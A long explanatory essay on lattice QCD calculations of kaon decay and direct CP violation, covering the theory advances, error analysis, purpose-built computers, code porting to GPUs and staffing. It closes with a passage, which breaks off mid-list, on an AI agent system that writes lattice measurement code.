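$A_0$ and $A_2$ are the amplitudes for decay into pion pairs with total isospin 0 and 2 (isospin is a symmetry between up and down quarks), and $\omega={\rm Re}A_2/{\rm Re}A_0$ is about 1/22. The phase shifts $\delta_0$ and $\delta_2$ describe how the two pions scatter off each other as they leave. Experiments have measured the real parts of the amplitudes precisely, so lattice calculations are mainly needed for the imaginary parts.

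### Two pions in a box

A lattice simulation runs in imaginary time, where the contribution of a state with energy $E$ shrinks as $e^{-Et}$. After a long time only the lowest-energy state is left. For two pions in an ordinary box, both are at rest in that state, and their total energy is about 280 MeV. A kaon has a mass of nearly 500 MeV, so the simulation gives the amplitude for a decay that does not conserve energy, and a faster computer would only have determined that wrong amplitude more precisely. In 1990 Luciano Maiani and Massimo Testa showed that this is a general problem in a large volume.

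For years, lattice physicists avoided the problem by computing simpler amplitudes and relating them to the real decay with the effective theory of mesons. According to *Preliminary results of $\Delta I=1/2$ and $3/2$, $K$ to $\pi\pi$ Decay Amplitudes* (2010), even a calculation of this kind with domain-wall sea quarks was inconclusive because its systematic errors were too large.

The way out came from taking the finite box seriously. Pions in a box can have only certain energies, and these shift when the pions attract or repel each other. Martin Lüscher showed in papers of 1986 and 1991 how to calculate the phase shift from the shifted energies. In 2001 he and Laurent Lellouch derived the factor $F$ that converts a decay amplitude in the box into the physical one:

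$$F=E_{\pi\pi}\sqrt{\frac{4\pi m_K}{k^3}\Big[q\,\phi'(q)+k\,\delta_0'(k)\Big]}$$

Here $E_{\pi\pi}$ is the energy of the pion pair, $k$ is the momentum of each pion, $q=kL/2\pi$ for a box of side $L$, and $\phi$ is a known function that depends on the shape of the box. Primes denote derivatives. A team can therefore choose $L$ so that one of the allowed energies matches the kaon's mass, and then correct for the effect of the box. The correction is accurate because most of it comes from $\phi$. In *Direct CP violation and the $\Delta I=1/2$ rule* (Abbott, Blum and colleagues, 2020), estimates of the slope of $\delta_0$ differed by 12%, but this changed $F$ by only 1.5%.

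### Operators that mix

The weak force acts at energies too high to simulate on any lattice, so theorists replace it with ten operators, seven of them independent, each of which combines four quark fields at one point. On a lattice without chiral symmetry, these operators mix with others that they would not mix with in continuous space. Domain-wall quarks, which Vadim Furman and Yigal Shamir adapted to QCD in the mid-1990s, preserve the symmetry well enough to prevent this extra mixing, which makes the renormalization manageable. A Japanese group led by Naruhito Ishizuka instead used Wilson quarks and relied on a different symmetry to restrict the mixing, though with unphysical pion and kaon masses.

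One unwanted contribution remains even with domain-wall quarks. Two of the four quark fields can close into a loop, which leaves an operator with two quark fields and a coefficient that grows as $1/a^2$. This contribution vanishes if the kaon and the pions have exactly the same energy. Otherwise it can be 20 times as large as the terms that matter, according to *Standard Model Prediction for Direct CP Violation in $K\to\pi\pi$ Decay* (Bai, Blum and colleagues, 2015). RBC/UKQCD subtracted it with a method that Amarjit Soni and four co-authors had published in 1985. Soni is also an author of the collaboration's 2015, 2020 and 2023 papers on this decay.

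### Giving the pions momentum

The pions still had to move, and one way to ensure this is to make the down-quark field change sign whenever it crosses the edge of the box. A charged pion contains one down quark or antiquark, so its wave changes sign too, and its smallest momentum in each direction is $\pi/L$ instead of zero. This method was enough for $A_2$, because isospin symmetry relates it to a fictitious decay into two positively charged pions. RBC/UKQCD computed $A_2$ with realistic masses in 2012, and by 2015 had a result in the limit of zero lattice spacing with errors of about 10%.

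The method fails for $A_0$, which also involves neutral pions, because the sign changes of the down quark and down antiquark in a neutral pion cancel. G-parity boundary conditions solve this by turning an up quark into a down antiquark as it crosses the edge, and a down quark into an up antiquark, with a minus sign. All three pions then change sign. Uwe-Jens Wiese described such boundaries in 1992, and Changhoan Kim and Norman Christ proposed them for kaon decay about ten years later. The strange quark has no partner to turn into, so Kim and Christ (2009), in *G parity boundary conditions and $\Delta I=1/2$, $K\to\pi\pi$ decays*, gave it a fictitious one to treat the kaon consistently. The simulation then takes the square root of a determinant to remove the partner's effect on the gluons, a step that resembles MILC's rooting.

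G-parity boundary conditions double the computing and also take a good deal of labor. Quarks can turn into antiquarks at the boundary, so people had to derive and program additional Wick contractions. The collaboration also could not use existing ensembles, because the gluon field has to obey matching boundary conditions. *Lattice simulations with G-parity Boundary Conditions* (2019) describes the collaboration's tests of the method on three small ensembles with these boundaries in zero, one and two directions.

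Noise was also a problem. A pion pair with isospin 0 has the same quantum numbers as the vacuum, so the correlator contains a large vacuum contribution. Subtracting this contribution does not remove its noise. The team halved the noise by creating the two pions four time steps apart, a technique from a 2012 doctoral thesis at Columbia. They halved it again by spreading each pion's quarks over a small region, using propagators from every point of the lattice to every other. Achieving the same fourfold reduction by adding configurations alone would have taken 16 times as many.

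### The 2015 result

Bai and colleagues used 216 configurations on a lattice of $32^3\times64$ points, with a side of 4.6 femtometres and nearly physical pion and kaon masses. They computed 75 diagrams and repeated the measurement from all 64 time steps. On half a rack of an IBM Blue Gene/Q, each configuration took 24 hours to generate and 20 hours to measure.

Two pions with the smallest allowed momentum would have a total energy of 549 MeV if they did not interact. The team found 498 ± 11 MeV, close to the kaon's 491 MeV, and the difference from 549 MeV gave a phase shift $\delta_0$ of 23.8° ± 4.9°. Their value for $\varepsilon'/\varepsilon$ was $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$, with a statistical error of $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$ and a systematic error of $4.6 \times 10^{-4}$, which put it 2.1 standard deviations below the experimental value.

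### How much of the wait was for computers

The 2015 calculation relied on ideas that were mostly old by then, as the dates in its reference list show:

| Idea | Year | Years before the 2015 result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction of the two-quark operator | 1985 | 30 |
| Phase shifts from energies in a box | 1986 | 29 |
| G-parity boundaries | 1992 | 23 |
| Domain-wall quarks for QCD | 1995 | 20 |
| Rome–Southampton renormalization | 1995 | 20 |
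| Lellouch–Lüscher relation | 2001 | 14 |
| All-to-all propagators | 2005 | 10 |
| Kaons with G-parity boundaries | 2009 | 6 |
| Pions created at separate times | 2012 | 3 |

The computing time required supports the view that the theory could not be applied until machines were fast enough. Including the time for the simulation to settle down, the runs add up to about 15 months on half a rack, which has a peak speed of roughly 100 teraflops. On a one-teraflop machine, the goal of US lattice physicists in the 1990s, the same runs would have taken more than a century.

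The team also could not have saved time by using heavier quarks. $A_2$ is small because two large contributions nearly cancel, and Abbott and colleagues say this cancellation becomes much weaker as the light quarks get heavier. *Preliminary results* calls its direct approach "brute force" and says that increasing computer power had brought the calculation within reach.

But by 2015 the amount of computing was modest for a national facility. Mira, an Argonne machine that did part of the work, had 48 racks, so the production runs were equivalent to about five days of its total capacity. They could not have finished in five days, because the updates run one after another. *Progress Towards an ab initio, Standard Model Calculation of Direct CP-Violation* (2013) reported that the project needed significant advances in computing and theory, particularly in getting the energies of the kaon and pions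 to match.

Kim and Christ had not yet worked out how to treat the kaon in 2005, so a Blue Gene/Q would not have been enough then, and no machine in 1995 could have run the calculation even if the theory had been complete. Computing was probably the main limit on $A_2$, which did not need G-parity, between 2001 and 2012. For $A_0$, the limits from computing and theory are hard to separate before 2009.

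### An excited state that more data did not remove

The phase shift was the first sign that something was wrong. A dispersive analysis, which combines scattering data with general constraints from quantum theory and needs no lattice, gives about 36°, roughly two standard deviations above the 2015 lattice value. The team suspected contamination from an excited state, although their checks had found none. Fits with one state and with two had agreed, and including earlier times had made no difference.

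Like the B meson's, the correlator of the pion pair is a sum over states:

$$C_{\alpha\beta}(t)=\sum_i A^i_\alpha A^i_\beta\,e^{-E_it}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ label the operators that create and destroy the pair, and $A^i_\alpha$ measures how strongly operator $\alpha$ couples to state $i$. The 2015 calculation used only one operator. The energies and couplings that Abbott and colleagues later found imply that the first excited state contributes about $0.22\,e^{-0.22t}$ times as much as the lowest one, with $t$ in time steps. That is 6% at step 6, where the fit began, and 2% at step 10. Because the contribution decays so slowly, noise can easily hide it.

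Starting the fit later reduces the contamination, but the signal falls faster. Each additional step lowers the contamination by only a fifth and raises the relative error by about 40%, so keeping the same precision takes twice as many configurations. By this rough estimate, halving the contamination would take about nine times as many.

Abbott and colleagues added two operators instead. One creates pions with larger momenta, and the other, called $\sigma$, creates a single quark-antiquark pair. Relative to the lowest state, the original operator and $\sigma$ couple to the first excited state with opposite signs, so the right combination of the two cancels it. In practice, the team fitted the correlators of all three operators together. The effect on the energy of the pion pair, with statistical errors only, was large:

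| Configurations | Operators | Energy (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| 216 (2015) | 1 | 497 ± 10 |
| 741 | 1 | 512 ± 5 |
| 741 | 3 | 480 ± 2 |

With a single operator, adding data reduced the error but moved the energy further from the final value, and the fit still looked excellent by the usual statistical test. With three operators, the phase shift was 32.3°, much closer to the dispersive value, with a statistical error of 1.0° and a systematic error of 1.8°.

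The errors also show the difference between adding data and improving the analysis. Going from 216 to 741 configurations should reduce a statistical error by a factor of $\sqrt{741/216}\approx1.9$, and the error on the lowest state's coupling fell by that factor. The error on its energy fell by a factor of 6.7. Achieving that with more data alone would have taken 45 times as many configurations, and the energy would still have been wrong despite its small statistical error.

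### Where the change in $\varepsilon'/\varepsilon$ came from

The new value of $\varepsilon'/\varepsilon$ was 21.7, with a statistical error of 2.6, a systematic error of 6.2, and a further 5.0 for effects that the simulation left out. To find out why it was so much higher than 1.4, Abbott and colleagues repeated the 2015 analysis on the new data and then changed one part at a time:

| Cumulative change | $\varepsilon'/\varepsilon$ (statistical error) |
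|---|---|
| Published in 2015 | 1.4 ± 5.2 |
| 741 configurations instead of 216 | 2.5 ± 2.1 |
| Updated inputs and analysis of the decay | 4.2 ± 2.0 |
| Renormalization at a higher energy scale | 6.5 ± 2.1 |
| New fit ranges | 12.8 ± 2.7 |
| Three operators instead of one | 21.7 ± 2.6 |

The new configurations account for only about 1 of the 20 units, while the operators account for 9 and the fit ranges for 6, though these shares depend on the order of the steps. The additional data also helped make the new fit ranges possible, by making it clearer where the fit should begin and compensating for the noise of starting later.

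If the statistical error scales in the usual way, the final analysis would have given about 22 ± 5 with 216 configurations, though such a complicated fit might have been unstable with so little data. Still, much of the improvement was probably available in 2015 to anyone who had thought to include $\sigma$, derived its Wick contractions and used the extra machine time to measure it.

The error-budget test would have missed this. Bai and colleagues estimated the error from excited states at no more than 5%, compared with 15% for renormalization and 12% for the lattice spacing. Yet the unrenormalized value of the matrix element that contributes most to ${\rm Im}A_0$ later rose by 70%, an increase that the 2020 paper attributes largely to excited states.

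### A faulty random-number generator and other mistakes

After publishing its 2015 result, the collaboration discovered an error in how its program produced the random numbers that start each update. The error created slight correlations between distant points of the lattice. Its effects were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the statistical errors, but the team included none of the 2015 configurations in the set of 741.

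Those configurations had taken about 400 days of half-rack time to generate and measure. The team limited the loss by starting seven new chains from the old configurations. Keeping all 216 would have reduced the statistical error by about 12%, which hardly matters next to the systematic errors. The new chains and a faster algorithm produced enough configurations for almost 1,300 measurements. The 2020 paper used about 60% of those configurations because measurement lagged behind generation.

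The collaboration also found a mistake in the literature it had used to estimate the effects of the finite lattice volume on $A_2$. An estimate of 6–6.5% fell to about 2.5% in a somewhat larger volume. The collaboration checked its code in part by computing all ten weak operators, although only seven are independent. The three relations among them held to about 1%.

### What limits the result now

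In 2015 Bai and colleagues expected an error of 10% of the measured value within five years. The combined error in 2020 was 8.4, or about half the measured value. Applying the published percentages to the part of $\varepsilon'/\varepsilon$ that comes from $A_0$ gives an approximate breakdown:

| Source of error in 2020 | Size | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetism and the up-down mass difference | 5.0 | New theory, then simulation |
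| Lattice spacing | 3.6 | Finer ensembles |
| Coefficients of the weak operators | 3.6 | Continuum diagrams |
| Statistics | 2.6 | More configurations and measurements |
| Size of the box | 2.1 | Larger lattices or better estimates |
| All others | 2.8 | Mixed |

Eliminating the statistical error would reduce the total error only from 8.4 to 8.0. Finer ensembles would help more, and they take a lot of machine time, especially since G-parity boundary conditions require new ensembles.

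The collaboration has since found a way to use ensembles it already had. *$\Delta I=3/2$ and $\Delta I=1/2$ channels* (Blum, Boyle and colleagues, 2023) uses a box with ordinary periodic boundaries, where the pions with the right energy are in an excited state. With several operators, which it used in 2020 to remove excited states, the team can now isolate this one. RBC/UKQCD had already generated periodic ensembles with spacings down to 0.07 femtometres for other projects, so better analysis could save it from generating new ones. But those boxes weren't chosen to match the kaon's mass, so the team has to interpolate between two energies.

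Their trial run used 258 configurations at a coarse spacing of 0.19 femtometres. It gave 29.4, with errors of 5.2 (statistical), 11.1 (systematic) and 5.0 (the omitted effects). This is consistent with the 2020 value but less precise. Tomii (2025), in *$\Delta I=1/2$ process of $K\to\pi\pi$ decay on multiple ensembles*, roughly doubled the data at that spacing and added data at a second spacing, 0.14 femtometres, which allowed a first attempt at extrapolating to zero spacing. The results are preliminary, and Tomii warns that grid errors may be significant on such coarse lattices. *Status and outlook of quark flavour physics* (2025), a conference review, describes the results as compatible with experiment and says the team plans to add a spacing of about 0.07 femtometres.

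The largest entry in the table comes from leaving out electromagnetism and the difference between the up and down quark masses, and finer lattices will not reduce it. These effects usually change a result by about 1%. But $A_0$ is 22 times as large as $A_2$, so adding even 1% of $A_0$ to $A_2$ can change $\varepsilon'$ by 20% or more. Including electromagnetism requires handling states of two pions and a photon, and theorists have not yet finished extending the work of Lüscher and Lellouch to three particles.

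In June 2026, Christ and Lundstrum, in *Isospin breaking corrections to a lattice QCD calculation of $\varepsilon'$*, proposed a way around this. They divide the photons at a momentum of about 0.5 GeV. States with photons above that fade quickly enough in imaginary time for a lattice calculation to handle them. Photons below it cause the difficulty, but their leading effects cancel in $\varepsilon'$, and Christ and Lundstrum estimate that what remains is only about 0.5% of its value. The estimate is inexact because it relies on the effective theory of mesons, but even if the remainder were several times larger, it would matter little at present. If the estimate holds, the collaboration can leave out the part that nobody knows how to compute, though somebody still has to write the code for the rest and find the machine time to run it.

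## Writing the code and moving it to new machines

RBC/UKQCD's 2015 kaon calculation ran on an IBM Blue Gene/Q, which physicists at Columbia, Brookhaven and Edinburgh had helped IBM design. USQCD's *National Computational Infrastructure for Lattice Gauge Theory*, a final report on the second round of SciDAC software funding, attributes the collaboration's early access to the machine to this design work. Peter Boyle of Edinburgh had a fast domain-wall solver running on the first hardware, and Chulwoo Jung of Brookhaven had already adapted the program that generates configurations.

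Lattice groups usually get a new computer on worse terms. Someone else designs it, and their programmers have no such head start.

### Computers that physicists built

In the spring of 1993, physicists at Columbia began designing QCDSP ("quantum chromodynamics on digital signal processors"), a computer built from Texas Instruments chips. According to Mawhinney's *The 1 Teraflops QCDSP computer*, a commercial teraflop computer would then have cost around $100 million, and the group hoped to build theirs with $3 million in parts.

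This was possible because lattice QCD needs much less from a computer than most science does. Each processor handles one block of space-time and mostly exchanges data with the processors for neighboring blocks. The group therefore wired the processors into a four-dimensional grid, which was cheap and simple to build.

The signal processor was a 50-megaflop chip of a kind used in modems and microwave ovens. It could fetch only one number from memory per cycle but needed two to work at full speed. Most of its work would be multiplying a 3×3 complex matrix by a vector, so the group designed a second chip that started fetching the rest of the matrix as soon as the program asked for the first entry. Their code copied the vector into the processor's small internal memory beforehand, so that in each cycle one number came from there and one from outside. The multiplication then ran at over 40% of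 peak speed. A complete node was about the size of a credit card and cost $68 in 1997.

Mawhinney says the parts for QCDSP cost about $4 million, and salaries for the small group, mostly physicists, who worked on it for five years added about $1.5 million. That makes labor roughly a quarter of the total, but the real share was probably larger. *Status of the QCDSP project* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) has 18 authors, and $1.5 million over five years is $300,000 a year, or less than $17,000 for each of them. Presumably universities and other grants paid for much of their time.

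The comparison with $100 million overstates QCDSP's savings a little, because the commercial price was for delivery in two years and QCDSP took five. If prices were halving every year and a half, a commercial machine delivered three years later would have cost about $25 million. That is still more than four times what QCDSP cost, so the physicists' labor saved a great deal of money, though the result was a single-precision machine with little memory that suited few other problems.

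Its successor was QCDOC, for "QCD on a chip". Columbia, the RIKEN-BNL Research Center and IBM began designing it in November 1999, and UKQCD joined soon after (Boyle, Chen and colleagues, 2004, *QCDOC*). Most of the development effort went into one custom chip. IBM supplied the processor and other standard parts, and the collaboration designed the circuits for memory access and communication. Data moved from one node's memory to its neighbor's in 600 nanoseconds, whereas ordinary Ethernet needed 5,000 to 10,000 just to begin a transfer. This mattered because spreading a fixed lattice over more processors leaves each with less to compute between exchanges.

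Brookhaven unveiled its QCDOC in May 2005, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Pioneering Supercomputer QCDOC Retires, Regenerates in 'Next-Generation' QCDCQ*, and ran it until the end of 2011. Physicists spent five and a half years working on the machine, which ran for six and a half. *Performance of machines for lattice QCD simulations* lists five QCDOC installations with about 45,000 nodes in total, so the work provided a lot of computing power.

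### The shared layers and the main codes

In 2001 the DOE began paying for lattice software through SciDAC. Brower, Christ and colleagues, in *National Computational Infrastructure for Lattice Gauge Theory*, the final report on the first round, describe a set of libraries that sit on top of one another:

- QMP passes messages between processors.
- QLA does the arithmetic at a single lattice site. Its C version has about 19,000 functions, which a script generates.
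- QDP applies an operation to the whole lattice at once, so that a physicist can write it in one line and ignore how the machine divides up the work.
- The top layer contains solvers and a few other routines that use most of the machine time. Programmers tune these by hand for each type of computer, often in assembly language.

A separate library, QIO, reads and writes files in the shared formats. The layers are meant to limit the work of a port (moving a program to a new type of machine). Programmers rewrite the lowest layer and the solvers, and the physics code should then need few changes.

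Hand-tuning is slow, but on QCDOC it brought the solvers to 42% of peak speed for domain-wall quarks and 45% for asqtad. Assuming ordinary compiled code would have run half as fast, matching the tuned solver would have taken a second 12,288-node machine. That machine would have cost nearly $5 million, based on the price Boyle, Chen and colleagues give for a smaller one.

These are the main codes in the United States:

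| Code | What it does | People behind it, where known |
|---|---|---|
| MILC | Complete suite for staggered quarks, begun around 1990 | Members of the MILC collaboration |
| CPS (Columbia Physics System) | Complete suite, used mainly for domain-wall quarks | Jung did most of the tuning for Blue Gene |
| Chroma | General suite, written from scratch on QDP | Three people at Jefferson Lab worked on linking it to QUDA |
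| QUDA | Solvers and other heavy routines for graphics processors, which other codes call | A student and a postdoc in 2008; 11 authors in 2012 |
| Grid | Newer library for both ordinary and graphics processors | Four authors on its first paper |

Ten universities and three national laboratories took part in the second round of SciDAC, and the developers held a teleconference every week. Even so, only a few people seem to have known each of these codes well enough to move it to a new machine.

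### Why a port takes so long

*Software Developments for Lattice QCD Calculations on Heterogenous Machines*, a talk at Oak Ridge by the long-standing MILC developer Steven Gottlieb, explains some of the reasons code has to be rewritten for new machines (Gottlieb 2013). The original MILC code kept all the data for each lattice site together in memory. This became inefficient when processors began fetching memory in larger blocks, so the developers switched to storing one variable for many successive sites in a row. Neither arrangement suits newer chips. Intel's Xeon Phi, for example, could apply one instruction to 16 numbers at once, but only if they were adjacent in memory. The code therefore has to store the first entry of a matrix for 16 sites, then the second entry for the same 16 sites, and so on.

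That change affects every routine that reads or writes a field. Gottlieb concluded that using the Xeon Phi well required a complete rewrite, and that anyone who skipped it would give up a factor of 8 to 16 in peak speed.

The other difficulty is that these chips can calculate much faster than they can read memory. At each site, the basic staggered operation multiplies eight matrices by eight vectors and adds the results, which takes 570 arithmetic operations and 768 bytes of input. Nvidia's K20X processor could read 250 billion bytes per second. Its speed on this operation, in billions of operations per second, was therefore at most

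$$250\times\frac{570}{768}\approx185$$

however fast it could do arithmetic. To raise this limit, somebody has to find a way to read less. A gluon matrix is unitary, so the program can store two of its three rows and work out the third while it would otherwise be waiting for data. This cuts the input to 576 bytes and raises the limit by a third. The trick fails for smeared links, which are not unitary in general, and improved staggered actions use those too. A programmer therefore has to know the physics of the action as well as the chip.

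Some of this labor is wasted when a type of hardware has no successors. Before working on graphics processors, Gottlieb had worked on code for the Cell, a chip in the Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos that turned out to have no long-term future. He wrote on one slide, "We can't completely rewrite our codes every three or four years." He also asked what would come next and whether anything learned so far would help.

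### Graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is close to what lattice QCD needs. One group had tried them by 2006, before Nvidia released CUDA, its system for writing general-purpose GPU programs. In the summer of 2008, Claudio Rebbi and Richard Brower at Boston University asked Kipton Barros, a graduate student in statistical physics, to look into GPUs. Barros and Kate Clark, a postdoc, wrote a solver that ran at more than 100 gigaflops on a single Nvidia card.

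Clark and another postdoc, Ron Babich, then made the solver for Wilson quarks two to three times faster, mostly by reducing how much data it had to read. One method was to do most of the work with 16-bit numbers and occasionally correct the answer with 64-bit ones. This is as accurate as a 64-bit calculation but moves much less data to and from memory. The code became QUDA. The gain was large for the work of a few people, two of them still in temporary jobs.

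QUDA's first solver was for Wilson quarks, and every other type of quark needed its own. According to Gottlieb (2012), *GPU & MIC for Lattice Field Theory*, work on the staggered version accelerated in 2009, when he spent a sabbatical at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois and Guochun Shi, who worked there, joined him. Large lattices do not fit on one GPU, so the programmers also had to divide them among many. By 2011 their staggered solver ran on 256 GPUs at 5.5 teraflops.

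A fast solver is not yet a fast calculation. If the solver takes a fraction $f$ of the running time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole program speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

With $f=0.9$ and $s=20$, the program runs only 6.9 times faster. Increasing $s$ to 100 would raise this only to 9.2, because the remaining tenth of the program takes most of the time. Programmers therefore had to move the rest as well, including the smearing of the links and the forces that update the gluon field.

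Moving the code to GPUs took years. In November 2012 Gottlieb reported that groups used GPUs more for analysis than for generating configurations, and mostly used 32 or fewer at a time. Simulations of hot matter were further along. By about then, Brookhaven and Bielefeld University had a program that generated configurations entirely on GPUs. In April 2013, nearly five years after the first QUDA solver, some of the MILC code still did not run on GPUs. Meanwhile, Nvidia had released new chips and physicists had invented new algorithms, which both required more programming.

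Moving the code to GPUs was slow compared with the Blue Gene/Q, where the solver was ready for the first hardware. Some of the Blue Gene programmers had worked on the machine's design, so they had known it years in advance, and it resembled machines they had already written code for. Nvidia had designed its GPUs for other customers, and lattice physicists had to adapt to them.

### Three vendors

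By 2022 the large DOE machines used GPUs from three companies, each with its own programming system: CUDA for Nvidia, HIP for AMD and SYCL for Intel. In their 2022 Snowmass paper, Boyle and colleagues identify three problems in writing one program that runs on all these GPUs and on CPUs. The commands for sending a loop to the GPU differ between systems. A local variable holds a single number in GPU code but a short row of numbers in fast CPU code. The programmer may also have to keep track of which data are in the GPU's memory and which are in main memory.

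The developers of Grid and QUDA solved this by writing their own general commands, which the software translates for whichever system the machine uses. Both libraries now run under all three systems. Boyle and colleagues still call the lack of a common standard a very significant burden, because the community has to repeat work for each system.

Boyle and colleagues report that the largest lattice codes have up to 200,000 lines and remain in use for at least ten years. Oak Ridge installed three leading machines within ten years: Titan in 2012, Summit in 2018 and Frontier in 2022. Porting a code takes several years, so a port that began on the day of delivery could take up half the time before the next machine arrived. This is why Boyle and colleagues want programmers involved years before installation.

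Even well-ported code can leave a machine waiting for data. By their figures, a Frontier node does arithmetic about 880 times as fast as a Blue Gene/Q node, but its connection to other nodes is only five times as fast. This matters little in the analysis stage, where many solves can run separately. It limits ensemble generation more, because each update needs the whole machine to work on one lattice. Further gains there depend partly on new algorithms that communicate less, so buying faster nodes can increase the need for research labor.

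Detmold's 2024 talk, *Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics Software Infrastructure and Computing*, describes moving Chroma from Titan to Summit and then to Frontier. It reports that generating configurations was 81 times as efficient on Summit as on Titan, partly because programmers had added a multigrid solver and a better method for updating the gluon field. A Summit node can read memory about 22 times as fast as a Titan node. If the factor of 81 is also per node, which Detmold does not specify, better algorithms and code contributed roughly a factor of four. Most of the changes for Frontier were in QUDA and the low-level layers, so the layers that SciDAC had funded twenty years earlier evidently still let programmers move Chroma to a new machine with only small changes to Chroma itself.

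### Multigrid: a solver that needed a new idea

Multigrid addresses a weakness of ordinary solvers. These start from a guess and reduce its error step by step. They quickly remove errors that vary from one site to the next, but errors that extend over long distances die away slowly, and the problem gets worse with lighter quarks and finer grids. A multigrid solver transfers the remaining error to a coarser grid, where a long distance is only a few steps, finds a correction there and brings it back:

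$$x\;\to\;x+P\,(P^\dagger DP)^{-1}P^\dagger\,(b-Dx)$$

Here $D$ is the quark matrix, $b$ is the source, $x$ is the current estimate of the solution, and $b-Dx$ measures how far $x$ is from solving $Dx=b$. The matrix $P$ maps a field from the coarse grid to the fine one, and $P^\dagger$ maps it from fine to coarse.

Choosing $P$ is easy for a problem like heat flow, because the slow errors are smooth and the coarse grid can hold averages over neighboring points. In QCD the gluon field rotates a quark's color irregularly from one site to the next, so the slow errors look jagged and averaging mostly cancels them. USQCD reports that lattice physicists had tried to make multigrid work for more than twenty years.

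The solution was to have the program compute the slow errors itself. It runs an ordinary solver for a while on an equation whose answer is zero, so what remains is mostly slow errors. It then cuts these errors into blocks and builds $P$ from them. The program has to repeat this for every configuration because the slow errors depend on the gluon field.

Brower, Rebbi, Clark, Babich and others developed this "adaptive" method with applied mathematicians, including James Brannick of Penn State and Steve McCormick of Colorado. It took them nearly four years, according to USQCD's *SciDAC3 Exascale Algorithms and Software for Lattice Field Theory*, and their first paper appeared in 2008. In a later test with Wilson-type quarks on a $32^3\times256$ lattice, multigrid was faster than the best ordinary solver by these factors:

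| Quark mass | Speed-up per solve |
|---|---|
| Strange quark | 2 |
| Light quark, heavier than in nature | 13.9 |
| Light quark, physical mass | 24.5 |

These figures exclude the setup, but at the physical mass the method makes up for the setup time after two or three solves on the same configuration, and some measurements need hundreds of solves.

At the rate USQCD's computing resources were growing, hardware alone would have taken about seven years to provide a factor of 25. A fairly small team produced the gain in about four years, although it applied only to the solver and only to Wilson-type quarks. In this case, more machine time could have replaced the missing idea, but it would have been very expensive.

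Judging by the table, the earlier failures probably did not delay the field by decades. Around 1990 most groups left out sea quarks or made them far too heavy, and multigrid helps little with heavy quarks. The missing idea became a serious limit only when computers were fast enough to simulate light quarks. The earlier groups may also have lacked problems on which the method would have shown a clear benefit.

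Staggered and domain-wall quarks, which US particle physicists mostly use, took longer because their matrices are harder to coarsen. At the usual masses, the eigenvalues of the Wilson matrix all lie on one side of zero in the complex plane, while those of the domain-wall matrix surround zero. A coarse version of the staggered matrix tends to acquire small eigenvalues unrelated to those of the original. Saul Cohen, another Boston postdoc, had formulated a first domain-wall version by 2011, and a method for staggered quarks appeared in 2018. In 2022 Boyle and colleagues still described achieving comparable gains for both as an open research activity.

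In the meantime, those groups could use another method, deflation, which calculates the slowest modes of the quark matrix once and removes them from every later solve. The Brookhaven group reported that deflation made its domain-wall solves more than ten times faster. Neither method helps as much with generating ensembles, because the gluon field keeps changing and the program has to repeat the time-consuming setup.

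### Moves to IBM, Nvidia and Google

Dong Chen and Alan Gara, who worked on QCDSP at Columbia, had moved to IBM by the time of an earlier paper also called *QCDOC*. Boyle, Chen and colleagues note that some designers of IBM's Blue Gene/L had also worked on QCDSP or QCDOC.

The GPU work led to more departures. Of the four Boston University postdocs who worked on QUDA or multigrid under SciDAC, Clark and Babich went to Nvidia, James Osborn to Argonne, and Cohen to the University of Washington. Shi, who had started the staggered version with Gottlieb, left for Google. By the end of 2012, three of QUDA's 11 authors were working in industry.

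In 2013, Gottlieb listed these departures among the reasons the GPU port was still unfinished. He did not estimate how much they had delayed the work, and new chips and algorithms would have kept the developers busy anyway. But he was clearly worried about who would take over, since many of the MILC developers were getting old and several of the younger ones did not yet have stable jobs.

Some people who moved to industry continued to contribute to lattice QCD. Clark and Babich kept working on QUDA at Nvidia, and by 2024 Clark was leading its development there with her own team. Nvidia was therefore paying for expert labor that the field had struggled to fund, on software that Detmold calls critical for lattice QCD. AMD and Intel also helped significantly in moving QUDA to their chips. Former lattice physicists at IBM helped design the Blue Gene computers, which might otherwise have suited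 lattice QCD less well.

The field has probably gained from this on balance, at least where people went to companies that make its computers. Shi's move to Google seems to have brought no comparable benefit. The arrangement also leaves the field dependent on the companies' decisions. Nvidia could assign Clark's team to other work, and lattice QCD is a very small customer compared with the technology companies that now dominate the market for such chips.

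Detmold counted eight lattice researchers at Nvidia in 2024. He said the flow of people to industry helped maintain the software, but in the same talk he warned of "evaporating talent". Budgets had been flat for years, companies paid better, and universities had very few ways to employ specialists in scientific computing. Former colleagues at Nvidia can help only as long as somebody in the field can work with them.

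### After the Exascale Computing Project

The Exascale Computing Project, a DOE program to prepare software for machines such as Frontier and Aurora, ran from 2016 to 2023. It paid for porting lattice QCD code to the new GPUs, work on multigrid, and research on keeping the sampling from slowing down on fine grids. The project and SciDAC together had invested more than $50 million in lattice software and algorithms since 2002, or a little over $2 million a year.

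SciDAC is now in its fifth round, which ends in 2027 and includes one lattice project for nuclear physics and one for particle physics. In 2022, Boyle and colleagues warned that the large codes have no secure model for long-term support. In 2024, Detmold was still asking for university posts for computational scientists.

Detmold projects 173 million node-hours of machine time for lattice QCD from 2025 to 2029, measured in Frontier nodes. Frontier has about 9,000 nodes, judging by the speeds that Boyle and colleagues list, so this would take the entire machine more than two years. Some of the time is to come from successors to Frontier and Perlmutter, and programmers will have to adapt the code again for those machines. The projection depends on someone paying for that work, but it extends two years past the end of the current SciDAC round.

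## AI agents doing lattice QCD work in 2026

Two years after Detmold warned about the loss of talent, lattice physicists had begun to give some of their programming, theory and data analysis to AI agents. An agent is a language model that plans a task, writes and runs code, and revises its work over many steps. An agent that takes over people's work should speed up a calculation that was held back by a shortage of people, but not by much if the shortage was of computer time.

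### Writing measurement code

With LQCDMaster, which Gao and colleagues released in July 2026, a physicist describes a calculation in ordinary language, for example a pion correlator with its source at a certain point. The system returns a script for PyQUDA, a Python interface to the QUDA library, and the files needed to run it on a cluster. It works in five steps:

1. A planner, which is a language model, writes down the ensemble, operators and propagators. A separate critic looks for flaws, and the planner revises.
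2. A physicist can review the plan and ask for changes.
3. A second model turns the plan into code, using notes that experts wrote on PyQUDA and its common pitfalls.
4. Whenever the code needs a Wick contraction, the model calls `generate_einsum`, an ordinary program that lists the valid pairings of quark fields and works out the signs and indices.
5. Automatic checks and a short test run look for errors before the full job starts.

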